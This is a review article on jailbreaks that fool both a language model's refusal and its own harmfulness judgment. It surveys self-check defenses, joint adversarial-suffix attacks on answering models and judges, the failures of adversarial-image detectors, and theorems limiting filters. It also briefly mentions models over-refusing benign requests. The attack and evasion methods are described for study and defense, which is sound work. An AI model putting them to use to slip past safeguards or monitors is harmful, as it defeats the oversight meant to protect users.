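# Adversarial attacks that also fool a model's own harmfulness judgments

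## Refusal, harmfulness judgments and the argument from recognition

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to carry out such a request anyway, usually by disguising the request or surrounding it with other instructions. A model that complies with a jailbreak will often still call the same prompt harmful when asked about it separately. Several defenses, and some explanations of why jailbreaks work, rely on this judgment. But an attacker who knows about it can try to write a single prompt that the model both complies with and judges harmless.

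In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested models on harmful requests, including one for a social media post encouraging dangerous behavior such as drunk driving. Three small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answered at most 8% of these requests when they were undisguised, but 90 to 100% with the most effective disguises. Yet when the researchers showed a model the disguised prompt and asked whether it was harmful, the model usually labeled it harmful. To measure how often models answer prompts they judge harmful, the researchers gave 500 disguised prompts to five open-weight models released in 2024, once as requests to answer and once as texts to judge.

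| Model | Judged harmful | Answered safely | Judged harmful, answered anyway | Judgment and refusal both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | 0.2% |

The gap is large in four of the five models, but the count supports only limited conclusions. It covers only harmful prompts, so a model that called everything harmful would score 100%. The prompts were also designed to get an answer, and nobody had tried to make them look harmless to a judge.

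### How models learn to refuse

A developer first pretrains a model to predict text from a very large corpus, then trains it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods for the second stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it produces its own answers and receives scores that reflect what people prefer. Some developers add scores based on written rules, and most use red teams, testers who look for failures that the developer can then train against. This training comes after the model has acquired its broad abilities, which is why *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) calls the resulting safeguards fragile and easy to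 reverse.

In their basic form, these methods reward the right kind of reply without requiring the model to first judge whether the request is harmful. They can also make models refuse too much. As *Risk and Refusal* (2026) notes, models often refuse benign requests that merely resemble harmful ones, and this has led developers to favor replies that help as far as is safe.

### Asking for a verdict separately

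A harmfulness judgment is an answer to the question of whether a text is harmful. It counts as a self-judgment when it comes from the same model that would answer the request, in a separate conversation with nothing carried over from the other. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), for example, a model reads a request, rates its harm from 1 to 5 and predicts whether it would refuse. The researchers then give the model the same request in a new conversation and record what it does. In *LLM Self Defense* (2023), Phute, Helbling and colleagues had a model answer first, then inserted the answer into a fixed question asking another instance of a model whether the text was harmful.

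These two designs give the judge different things to read, and that difference matters a good deal for an attacker. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, distinguish three arrangements:

- An input-only check reads the user's prompt. It is the cheapest, because a flagged prompt never reaches the answering model, but it exposes the judge directly to the attacker's words.
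- An output-only check reads the model's answer. The system must produce the whole answer first and throw it away if the judge flags it. The attacker can influence what the judge sees only through the answering model.
- An input-output check reads both. The judge has the most context, the cost is highest, and the attacker's words reach the judge again.

A model may recognize harm much more easily in a plainly worded answer than in a disguised prompt. Its success at judging answers is therefore weaker evidence that it recognized the harm in the prompt.

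### Terms for attacks and measurements

Many deployed systems use a separate guard model to classify prompts or responses and block those it flags. Meta's Llama Guard series is a widely used example. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK*, a survey of such guards, that to beat one, an attack must get the text past the guard and still make the answering model produce the harmful content. The same condition applies if the answering model's own judgment replaces the guard.

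An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute how each change to a prompt would shift the model's output, while one with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies. Some attacks add an adversarial suffix to the end of the request. An automated search tunes this string to make the model comply, and the result usually looks like gibberish to a person.

A static attack is designed without regard to the defense it is used against. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense and optimized against it. A joint attack is an adaptive attack in which one prompt must get past both the refusal and the harmfulness judgment.

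The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets past the defense being measured. The ASR depends on the scorer, the model or person that decides whether an attack worked. Brown and colleagues count any output without typical refusal words as a success. Ding and colleagues also used a list of refusal words, and had GPT-4o score harm from 1 to 5. The two measures can disagree badly. In one of their tests of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the word list gave an ASR of 56%, while the average harm score was 1.00, the lowest possible.

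For joint attacks the figure of interest is the joint success rate, the share of harmful requests for which refusal and judgment both fail on the same prompt. For *N* requests,

joint success rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *cᵢ jᵢ*,

where *cᵢ* is 1 if the model complies with prompt *i* and 0 otherwise, and *jᵢ* is 1 if the judge calls that prompt harmless and 0 otherwise. Two separate failure rates do not determine it. If refusal fails on 60% of prompts and judgment on 10%, the joint rate can lie anywhere from 0 to 10%, depending on whether the failures fall on the same prompts. The last column of the table above gives this rate for prompts that targeted only the refusal.

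A judge can achieve a low joint rate by flagging nearly everything, so the joint rate has to be reported with the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the judge flags as harmful. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that defenses in which a model scrutinizes prompts or answers frequently refuse safe prompts, in one case more than half of a test set. Brown and colleagues found that four language models acting as judges flagged at most 2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but between 68 and 100% of similar prompts followed by an adversarial suffix. Whether a judge should let such prompts through is debatable, but the result means that a verdict of "harmful" on an attacked prompt may be a reaction to the strange suffix and tell us little about whether the model understood the request.

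### Two proposed causes of jailbreaks

The most widely cited explanation of jailbreaks comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They proposed two causes.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. An attacker can write a prompt for which refusing would go against what the model learned about following instructions or continuing text, and the model sometimes complies. Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining draws on far more varied data than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training did not cover. A harmful request may get a helpful answer if it comes in a form that the model can read but that safety training did not include.

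Wei and colleagues tested the idea by building attacks from each principle and comparing some of them with near-identical prompts that lacked the supposed cause. These altered prompts were much less effective or failed entirely. For each of 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against that type. Both models are long out of date, and because they were closed, the researchers could confirm the causes only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two principles a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported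 support for mismatched generalization, after combinations of attack techniques worked on a model that resisted each technique alone.

Competing objectives is the cause of jailbreaks that predicts the model will still judge the text harmful. The objectives conflict because the user wants an answer that safety training forbids. Asking the model whether the text is harmful removes the conflict, since "yes, this is harmful" is both helpful and safe. Role-play jailbreaks fit this account. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found that a model can stop refusing even though the harmful request stays in plain view and remains distinguishable, inside the model, from a harmless counterpart.

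Mismatched generalization predicts different results depending on where a model's sense of what is harmful comes from. If it comes mainly from pretraining, the model should still recognize harm in unfamiliar forms, as far as it can read them. If it comes from safety training, the judgment should fail on the same forms as the refusal. Results from Chu and colleagues lean toward the first possibility. They gave nine models harmless tasks, such as translation, to perform on harmful text. On average across the models, translation produced harmful output for 51% of the texts, and an explicit instruction to check for safety first substantially reduced harmful responses. The models could evidently recognize the harm at least some of the time, but the task did not prompt them to check for it. Because the check took place in the same context as the task, this is only indirect evidence about self-judgment.

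### The argument from recognition

Many researchers have drawn a conclusion from the gap between judging and refusing. Written out in steps, the argument from recognition runs:

1. Asked in a separate context, the model judges a certain prompt harmful.
2. It could not do so without the knowledge needed to recognize the harm in that prompt.
3. So when the model complies with the prompt, missing knowledge is not the reason.
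4. A failure with some other reason lies in the connection between what the model knows and what it does, and developers can repair that connection through training or an added check.
5. So the gap can be closed.

Some researchers stop at step 3 and use it as a diagnosis. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, conclude from internal signals that a model's understanding of harmfulness is more robust than its decision to refuse. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models that recognize that a request is harmful and then generate reasons to fulfill it, which also places the failure after recognition.

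Self-checks depend on the whole argument from recognition. Phute and colleagues claim in the subtitle of *LLM Self Defense* that models "know they are being tricked", and they built a filter that relies on this supposed knowledge. Ding and colleagues built a defense that has the model assess a request before replying, and reported that it stopped 99% of attacks on average. All seven attack methods they tested were older than the defense, so the figure applies to static attacks.

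The argument can also be applied to future models. If judging harm is an exercise of general understanding, models should get better at it, and so more robust, as they become more capable. The table gives this some support, since the larger Llama and Qwen models judged better than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama also refused less often. Two 2025 papers provide related evidence, though neither concerns self-judgment. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI's reasoning models resisted common jailbreaks better when they spent more computation before answering. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, larger guard models were more robust.

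Wei and colleagues expected less benefit from scale, because a larger model still has competing objectives and can understand more kinds of disguised requests. Some attacks worked on GPT-4 but not on its smaller predecessor, which could not parse them. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) likewise found that some optimized attacks succeeded more often against larger models, though the increase was smaller in the GPT family. Wei and colleagues concluded that a safeguard must be as sophisticated as the model it protects. Self-judgment is appealing partly because it meets that standard automatically.

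Each premise can be challenged even when no one attacks the judgment. The first does not hold for every jailbreak, since *HARC* (2026) found that some attacks leave a model's internal signal of harm intact and others suppress it. The suffix results above cast doubt on the second. On the fourth, *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose actions in a simulated workspace and sometimes prefer an action they have correctly judged forbidden. The researchers altered the models' internal states to push the verdict further toward "block". At the standard strength, this shifted the choice of action only 1.0 to 3.6% as much as altering those states to change the choice directly. Better recognition therefore need not produce better conduct. Other methods may still close the gap between the two, and sometimes a simple prompt is enough. Kabir and Tiganj retrained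 a Qwen model with rewards for harmful answers, and it still rated harmful requests as violations. Instructing it to reflect on safety first cut its harmfulness score from 5.00 to 1.00 on a five-point scale.

A joint attack can make the first premise false. Most of the evidence for that premise comes from prompts that were selected because they defeated a refusal, not because they defeated the harmfulness judgment. The judgment may have survived them because it is robust, or only because nobody had attacked it. Once a developer uses the judgment as a check, attackers have a reason to try. Brown and colleagues ask whether an adversary can attack the answering model and the judge at the same time. If one prompt defeats both, the argument doesn't apply to that prompt, and the compliance might be due to missing knowledge after all. How much this matters depends on how often joint attacks succeed,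 how much more effort and access they need than ordinary jailbreaks, and how many harmless prompts the judge must flag to block them.

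## Theory: whether a second check is harder to fool

The argument from recognition allows for two repairs. Developers can add the judgment as a separate check, or train the model to refuse whatever it judges harmful. A fooled judgment affects the two repairs differently. To see how, let *C* be the set of prompts, among *N* harmful ones, on which the refusal fails (*cᵢ* = 1 in the formula for the joint success rate), and let *J* be the set on which the judgment fails (*jᵢ* = 1).

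### The either/or gate and the trained refusal

A system with an added check blocks a prompt if the model refuses it or the judge flags it. A harmful prompt gets through this either/or gate only if it lies in both failure sets, and their overlap cannot be larger than either set:

|*C* ∩ *J*| ≤ min(|*C*|, |*J*|).

The gate is at least as secure against any attacker as the stronger of its two parts, the refusal and the check, provided the refusal stays as it was. A developer who relaxes the refusal training because a check has been added loses this guarantee.

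If the developer instead trains the model to refuse exactly when the judge flags a prompt, and the training works perfectly, then *C* = *J*. Fooling the judgment is now enough to get an answer, and the system is only as robust as the judgment. If the training works imperfectly, so that refusal and judgment disagree on a share δ of the prompts, then

|*C*|/*N* ≤ |*J*|/*N* + δ.

This bound holds only for the prompts on which someone measured δ. An attacker can search for others on which the two disagree.

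Suppose an attacker has ten harmful prompts. The model complies with prompts 1 to 6, and the judge calls prompts 6 and 7 harmless.

| System | Prompts that get through | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal alone | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Judgment alone | 6, 7 | 20% |
| Either/or gate | 6 | 10% |
| Refusal trained to match the judgment | 6, 7 | 20% |

The trained refusal stops prompts 1 to 5 but lets through prompt 7, which the original refusal would have caught. Adding the same judge as a gate after the trained refusal would change nothing, because the two now fail on the same prompts.

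The gate blocks any prompt that either check flags, so it catches harmful prompts that only one check misses, but it also combines the false positives of both. If the refusal wrongly blocks one of ten harmless prompts and the judge wrongly flags two others, the gate blocks three, while the trained refusal blocks two.

So far the prompts have been fixed. If an attacker rewrites them until the judge calls nine of the ten harmless, the trained refusal fails on all nine. The gate fails only on those the model still answers, which could be anywhere from none to all nine. If refusal and judgment depend on the same internal representation of harm, a rewrite that defeats one will tend to defeat the other, and the gate loses most of its advantage. If changes that fool the judge make it harder to get past the model's refusal, the gate keeps its advantage. We can't tell from theory alone which case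 is closer to the truth.

### Detectors for adversarial images

Researchers working on image classifiers met the same problem years before jailbreaks existed. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Most attempts to make classifiers label such inputs correctly had failed by 2017, so researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. A classifier with a detector is an either/or gate, since an attack has to produce a wrong label and avoid rejection.

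Early results were promising. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that adversarial inputs come from a different statistical distribution than natural ones. It also reported that a classifier with an extra output for adversarial inputs either caught more than 80% of them or forced the attacker to make much larger changes.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first was unaware of the detector, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew how the developer had trained it but had to practice on a substitute. The fully informed attacker defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

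The classifier with the extra output was among the ten. On images of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples made by the unaware attacker. The fully informed attacker succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. The attacker with a substitute succeeded 98% of the time.

Two other detectors resemble self-judgment more closely, because they draw on the classifier itself. One uses the classifier's inner layers, and on small color photographs the fully informed attacker beat it with alterations 34% larger than before, which were still invisible to people. The other measures how much the classifier's answer varies when random parts of the network are switched off. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack, and they defeated it only after reformulating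 the attack's objective. They warn that using the most obvious objective often makes a defense look much stronger than it is. For the same reason, one failed joint attack on a language model is weak evidence of robustness.

The comparison with language models has limits. These detectors responded to traces of tampering, which an attacker can remove without changing what the picture shows. A harmfulness judgment responds to content, and a jailbreak has to keep enough of the harmful request for the model to act on it. That may make the judgment harder to fool than an image detector. But someone writing a jailbreak also has more freedom than an image attacker, because they can change every word instead of having to stay close to an original.

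### Tramèr's reduction from classification to detection

Carlini and Wagner's attacks left open whether a better detector would withstand attack. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any robust detector could be used to build a robust classifier, given unlimited computing time.

In this setting, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust for a natural input *x* at distance ε if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered input within distance ε of *x*. An ordinary classifier has no option to reject, so to be robust it must label every altered input correctly. The theorem runs:

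*Given a detector that mislabels or rejects a share α of natural inputs and fails to be robust at distance ε for a share β, one can construct a classifier that mislabels at most a share α of natural inputs and fails to be robust at distance ε/2 for at most a share β.*

The proof is short. Take a natural input *x* for which the detector is robust, and let *x̂* be an altered version with *d*(*x*, *x̂*) ≤ ε/2. The new classifier first runs the detector on *x̂*. If the detector gives a label, the label is correct, because *x̂* is within ε of *x*. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of *x̂* for an input that the detector accepts. At least one exists, since *x* itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Whichever accepted input *x′* the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

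*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x′*) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So the detector labels *x′* correctly, and the classifier outputs the same label. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. A similar argument turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. Allowing a model to reject inputs therefore about doubles the distance at which it can be robust.

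The search is intractable for a neural network, so the theorem does not rule out an efficient detector even where nobody can build an efficient robust classifier. Tramèr replies that classifiers seem to lack robustness because they have too little data rather than too little computing power, and the construction needs no additional data. If he is right, a very robust detector should surprise us almost as much as a very robust classifier.

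Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack, while the best existing classifier reached 30% at the same distance. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the developers had not tried adaptive attacks.

The proof needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Jailbreaks have no agreed measure of this kind, so the theorem sets no numerical limit on the robustness of self-judgment. It is still a reason for suspicion when a judgment appears far more robust than a refusal, since both have to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones under attack.

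### Limits on filters that judge meaning

Several researchers have proved limits on language-model filters without assuming that an attacker makes small changes. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge a text by its meaning. Its first result concerns text that contains computer programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior belongs to a given class, unless the class contains every possible behavior or none. No filter can therefore sort all programs correctly into permitted and forbidden ones. The theorem does not strictly apply in practice, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, because real computers have finite memory and real prompts have limited length.

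Their second result covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that

- the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output that the user describes;
- a transformed text counts as forbidden if the recipient can turn it back into a forbidden one;
- the filter has no information about which transformations the recipient can reverse.

Any innocent-looking output might then be a forbidden text in another form, so a filter that must never make a mistake has to permit or forbid everything. Language models often get transformations wrong, which weakens the first assumption, although tools such as code interpreters can restore it. The standard is also extreme, because the filter must treat a text as forbidden if some recipient might be able to extract something forbidden from it. The theorem does not extend to filters on prompts.

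Glukhov and colleagues add that a user could assemble something harmful from several individually harmless answers. A system that judges each exchange by itself would find nothing to flag.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) turns the first kind of result into an exact condition. The paper assumes a model that can produce every possible text. An error-free guard for its outputs exists if and only if some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. If no such algorithm exists, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and a guard that catches every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The same limit applies to a guard that is itself a language model.

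These theorems don't rule out very good guards. As Amer and colleagues point out, the theorems set no minimum average error rate, and a guard's mistakes can be infinite in number but still rare. A low average error rate is only partly reassuring because attackers look for the mistakes, but the theorems don't provide a method for finding them.

### Limits on filters with less computation than the model

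In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that have limited time and may make some errors. Their main theorem is about filters that read prompts, and it has three important assumptions.

- The filter runs much faster than the answering model and has no access to its weights.
- The filter must accept most ordinary harmless prompts, and these prompts vary a good deal.
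- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a chosen amount of computing time to solve, even on many processors at once.

Under these assumptions, there is a model for which an attacker can quickly generate prompts that make it produce harmful output and that no filter of this kind can tell from ordinary ones.

Ball and colleagues built the model for the proof and concede that its behavior is contrived. They argue that one example is enough, because an outside body that imposes a filter without access to a model's weights needs the filter to work for any model. This argument is good when a regulator distrusts the developer, but weaker when a developer filters prompts to its own model and has no reason to think that model resembles the one in the proof.

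Two further theorems drop the condition on speed and rule out every filter that runs in polynomial time, which covers more or less any practical algorithm. But they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by holding the private key that matches a public one.

The theorem about outputs is stronger in one respect, since it covers filters that use more computation than the model itself. But it applies only to harm that neither the model nor the filter can measure directly, and that may take more time to work out from the text than either has. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that saves money by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. They note that a filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize in an output. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates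 the theorem in a more general cryptographic framework.

The paper appeared in 2026 under a narrower title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, by Ball, Gluch and colleagues. The new abstract ties the result on prompts to the difference in computation between filter and model, and it drops the claim that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. The new version adds a small experiment with disguises that the answering model has to work to decode. The disguises raised the share of jailbreaks that got past one small guard model from 34% to between 66 and 88%, but made less difference to a second guard, which already missed 79% without them. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) also looks for a minimum level of harm that remains when limited filters surround a fixed model. It measures harm by keywords, which is a crude basis for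 a claim about intrinsic limits.

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared defenses that flag adversarial inputs with defenses that respond to them correctly, which they call mitigation. They proved that the two are equivalent for classification, where each input has one right label. For generation, where many answers may be right, they constructed a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The task is artificial, but it shows that a model could in principle respond safely to prompts that no judge can identify as attacks.

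### Whether the limits apply to a judge as capable as the model

A self-judgment uses the same model as the answer, so it need not be weaker or slower. If it gets as much computation as the answer, the main theorem of Ball and colleagues does not apply. The theorems with keys do not apply either, because they assume the model has a key that the filter lacks, and a second copy of the model would have the same key.

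Ball and colleagues deliberately excluded filters as powerful as the model. They argue that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would also have to ask how to align the filter. The first objection matters little for self-judgment, where the developer already has the model and only runs it twice. The second is more serious, because a model that is harmful by design, like the one in their proof, cannot be trusted to judge its own prompts. A model designed to refuse harmful prompts, but fooled by certain disguises, might still judge the disguised prompts well.

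However, a check with the same capacity as the model it checks may still do less computation. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so it does much less for a one-word verdict than for a long answer. It might decode a disguised request while writing a long reply but miss it when asked for a quick yes or no. A developer who keeps the judgment short to save money therefore brings back some of the inequality that the theorem depends on.

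Some theory supports giving the judge more time. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026), a rewrite of Gluch and Goldwasser's earlier paper, proves that for some generative tasks, a defense that does extra computation after receiving the input is stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. The extra computation is roughly the square root of that budget. However, the defense in the proof does not reuse the trained model, so it resembles a separate, specially built check more than a model that reasons longer about a prompt.

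The same paper has a result on classification, which is closer to what a harmfulness judge does. For every learnable classification task, there is either a single attack that fools all defenders with roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, without standing out from natural inputs, or a defense that withstands all attackers with roughly the square root of the defender's resources. An earlier theorem in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch et al., 2025) allowed a third possibility, a hidden watermark in the model. If judging harmfulness were a task of the first kind, one attack could defeat both the refusal and every judge within that resource limit. Nobody has shown which kind it is, and the answer could differ between types of harm.

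The theorem about outputs covers a model judging itself at full capacity, because it allows for filters stronger than the model. It matters for plans and advice whose consequences are hard to foresee, but it has little bearing on the usual jailbreak, where the attacker wants text that any informed reader would recognize as harmful. The results of Glukhov and colleagues and Amer and colleagues don't depend on the judge's capacity, but they rule out only a perfect judge.

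No known theorem implies that a self-judgment with enough computation must fail against ordinary jailbreaks, or that it will withstand them. Using the same model to respond and to judge also has a practical weakness that these theorems don't cover. An attacker who has the model's weights also has the judge, and can practice attacking both together. A separate guard with secret weights would force the attacker to practice on a substitute. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, this was only a modest obstacle, because attacks developed on substitutes usually still worked, though they needed larger changes to the input.

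## Experiments in which one model both answers and judges

Theory does not settle whether a prompt that gets past a model's refusal will also fool the same model's judgment of harm. Researchers have tested this by having copies of one model answer harmful requests and judge them. Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than current ones.

### The claim that models know they are being tricked

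The claim goes back to a 2023 paper by Phute and colleagues. In a small experiment, they collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Each model then judged its own answers and the other's. Both flagged 98% of their own harmful answers. GPT-3.5 flagged no harmless answers, while Llama 2 flagged 9% of its own harmless answers and 38% of GPT-3.5's. Those two figures rose to 42% and 80% when the question about harm came before the text instead of after it. The harmless answers that Llama 2 flagged included instructions for opening a spreadsheet.

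The experiment supports the view that these models could recognize harm in a finished answer. It doesn't show whether they knew they were being tricked, because the judge never read the prompt that contained the trick. The harmful answers from Llama 2 were also easy to judge, since Phute and colleagues had picked explicitly harmful ones by hand. They did not attack the judge, and they tried and failed to reproduce a well-known suffix attack on the answering model.

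Within months, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) tested attacks adapted to a check of this kind in *PRP*. With the larger model Vicuna-33B both answering and judging, the check cut attack success from 90% to 14%, but the adapted attacks raised it back to 61–73%.

### Suffixes aimed only at the refusal

Brown and colleagues ran the most direct test of self-judgment. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and had GPT-4 write 100 harmless ones for comparison. Three small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, answered the requests. Vicuna, Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-4 then judged the prompt, the answer or both. Only Vicuna and Llama-2 served as both answerer and judge.

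The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal words and the judge cleared it, which probably overstates the harm. The paper describes an attacker who can only send queries, but the researchers built their suffixes with a search that uses a model's gradients, so the experiments test an attacker who has the weights of at least one model.

The first experiments used suffixes that targeted only the answering model. The table gives the attack success rate for the two models that judged their own prompts or answers.

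| Model in both roles | No suffix, no judge | Suffix, no judge | Suffix, judge reads prompt | Suffix, judge reads answer | Suffix, judge reads both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2 | 0% | 45% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

The suffix made Vicuna answer almost every prompt, but a second copy of Vicuna flagged all of the same prompts, as did Llama-3. GPT-4 flagged 99%. Products built to detect harmful content did worse. Llama Guard 2 caught 92% of the prompts with Vicuna's suffix, Google's Perspective service caught 83%, OpenAI's moderation service caught 7%, and Microsoft Azure's caught 3%.

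Brown and colleagues concluded that adversarial suffixes can get past a model's refusal but "do not compromise the same model's ability to classify input as harmful". If they are right, the first premise of the argument from recognition would hold for all such attacks.

### Whether the judges recognized harm or odd text

The judges may have been reacting to the suffixes, since they also flagged most harmless requests that had one. Brown and colleagues tested harmless requests on their own, with an untrained filler suffix, and with a suffix trained to attack Vicuna.

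| Judge reading the prompt | Harmful request, trained suffix: flagged | Harmless request alone: flagged | Harmless request, filler suffix: flagged | Harmless request, trained suffix: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| Llama-2 | 100% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 68% |

Vicuna, Llama-2 and Llama-3 flagged every request with a trained suffix, harmful or not, so their verdicts on these prompts don't show whether the request was harmful. Vicuna flagged most harmless requests even when the suffix was only filler, so odd text was enough to make it flag a request. GPT-4 flagged harmful requests at a rate 31 percentage points higher than harmless ones, which suggests that the request itself had some effect on its verdict.

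The three smaller judges flagged every harmful request that had no suffix, and they may have recognized the harm in the attacked prompts too. But a judge that flags everything would produce the same result, so the experiment can't show whether they did. The judges may instead have taken the trained suffix for a sign of an attack. That would be a sensible reason to block a prompt, and it would rarely affect ordinary users, who seldom write such strings. But it would not be recognition of harm in the request, and it would not protect against a jailbreak written in normal prose.

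Some of the false positive figures also look doubtful. Azure's service reportedly flagged 100% of harmless requests with a trained suffix, but only 3% of harmful ones. OpenAI's service shows the same pattern, with 69% and 7%. These false positive and detection rates are hard to reconcile. The figures for the four language models do not conflict in this way.

The tests in which the judge read only the answer are better evidence that a model can recognize harm. Answers to these attacks contain no adversarial suffix for the judge to react to, and the four judges flagged at most 4% of answers to ordinary harmless requests. When Vicuna or Llama-2 both answered and judged, judging the answers cut attack success to 0% and 1%, respectively. Like the results of Phute and colleagues, these results support the claim that a model can recognize harm in a plainly written answer, though not necessarily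 in the prompt.

### Suffixes aimed at refusal and judgment together

Brown and colleagues then attacked both roles at once and tried several ways of doing so. The table gives the results for the method that optimized a single suffix for both goals together.

| Answering model | Judge | Judge reads | Model complied | Judge flagged | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Llama-2 | Prompt | 27% | 0% | 27% |
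| Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | Prompt | 81% | 31% | 57% |
| Llama-2 | Llama-2 | Prompt and answer | 28% | 77% | 15% |
| Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | Prompt and answer | 43% | 76% | 21% |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 | Prompt and answer | 43% | 90% | 10% |

The paper does not name the answering model for every result, so the pairs in the table are partly inferred. Brown and colleagues compare Llama-2's 27% with its earlier success rate as an answering model, which implies that Llama-2 both answered and judged. The compliance rate is 43% with Vicuna, GPT-4 or any of three commercial moderation services as the judge. So the researchers apparently built one set of prompts against Vicuna, had Vicuna answer them, and then showed the same prompts and answers to the other judges.

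GPT-4's accuracy of 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 was not judging prompts that it would answer itself, and the suffix had probably not been optimized against it. Vicuna had answered all ten of the prompts that GPT-4 missed, so 10 of the 43 attacks that worked on Vicuna also got past a much stronger judge, apparently by transfer alone. The moderation services let through between 30 and all 43 of these attacks.

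When models judged themselves, suffixes left their judgment intact only if they were designed without regard to the judge. Llama-2 flagged all 100 harmful requests without a suffix, but none of them with a joint suffix, which targets the judge as well as the answering model. These results contradict the claim that suffixes leave judgment intact, and the stronger claim in the paper's discussion that the judges consistently recognized attacked inputs whichever suffix was attached. An appendix reports that, during the training of one joint attack, the judge was "significantly easier to attack" than the answering model.

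Kabir and Tiganj found a similar split among attacks on a model's weights. Some leave the model's judgments of harmful requests intact, and others ruin them.

Vicuna's refusal and judgment failed on the same prompts about as often as unrelated failures would when it judged the prompts alone, but more often when it also read the answers. With prompts alone, its refusal failed on 81% and its judgment on 69%. Unrelated failures would have coincided on about 56% of prompts, and both failed on 57%. When Vicuna read both prompt and answer, its judgment failed on 24 prompts, and it had answered 21 of them. Unrelated failures would have overlapped on only about ten. This second comparison is harder to interpret, because the answer affects the verdict and a judge may treat an answer differently from a refusal. When Llama-2 read only the prompts, its judgment failed on all of them, so the joint failure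 rate equaled the refusal's failure rate, the highest that the bound for an either/or gate allows.

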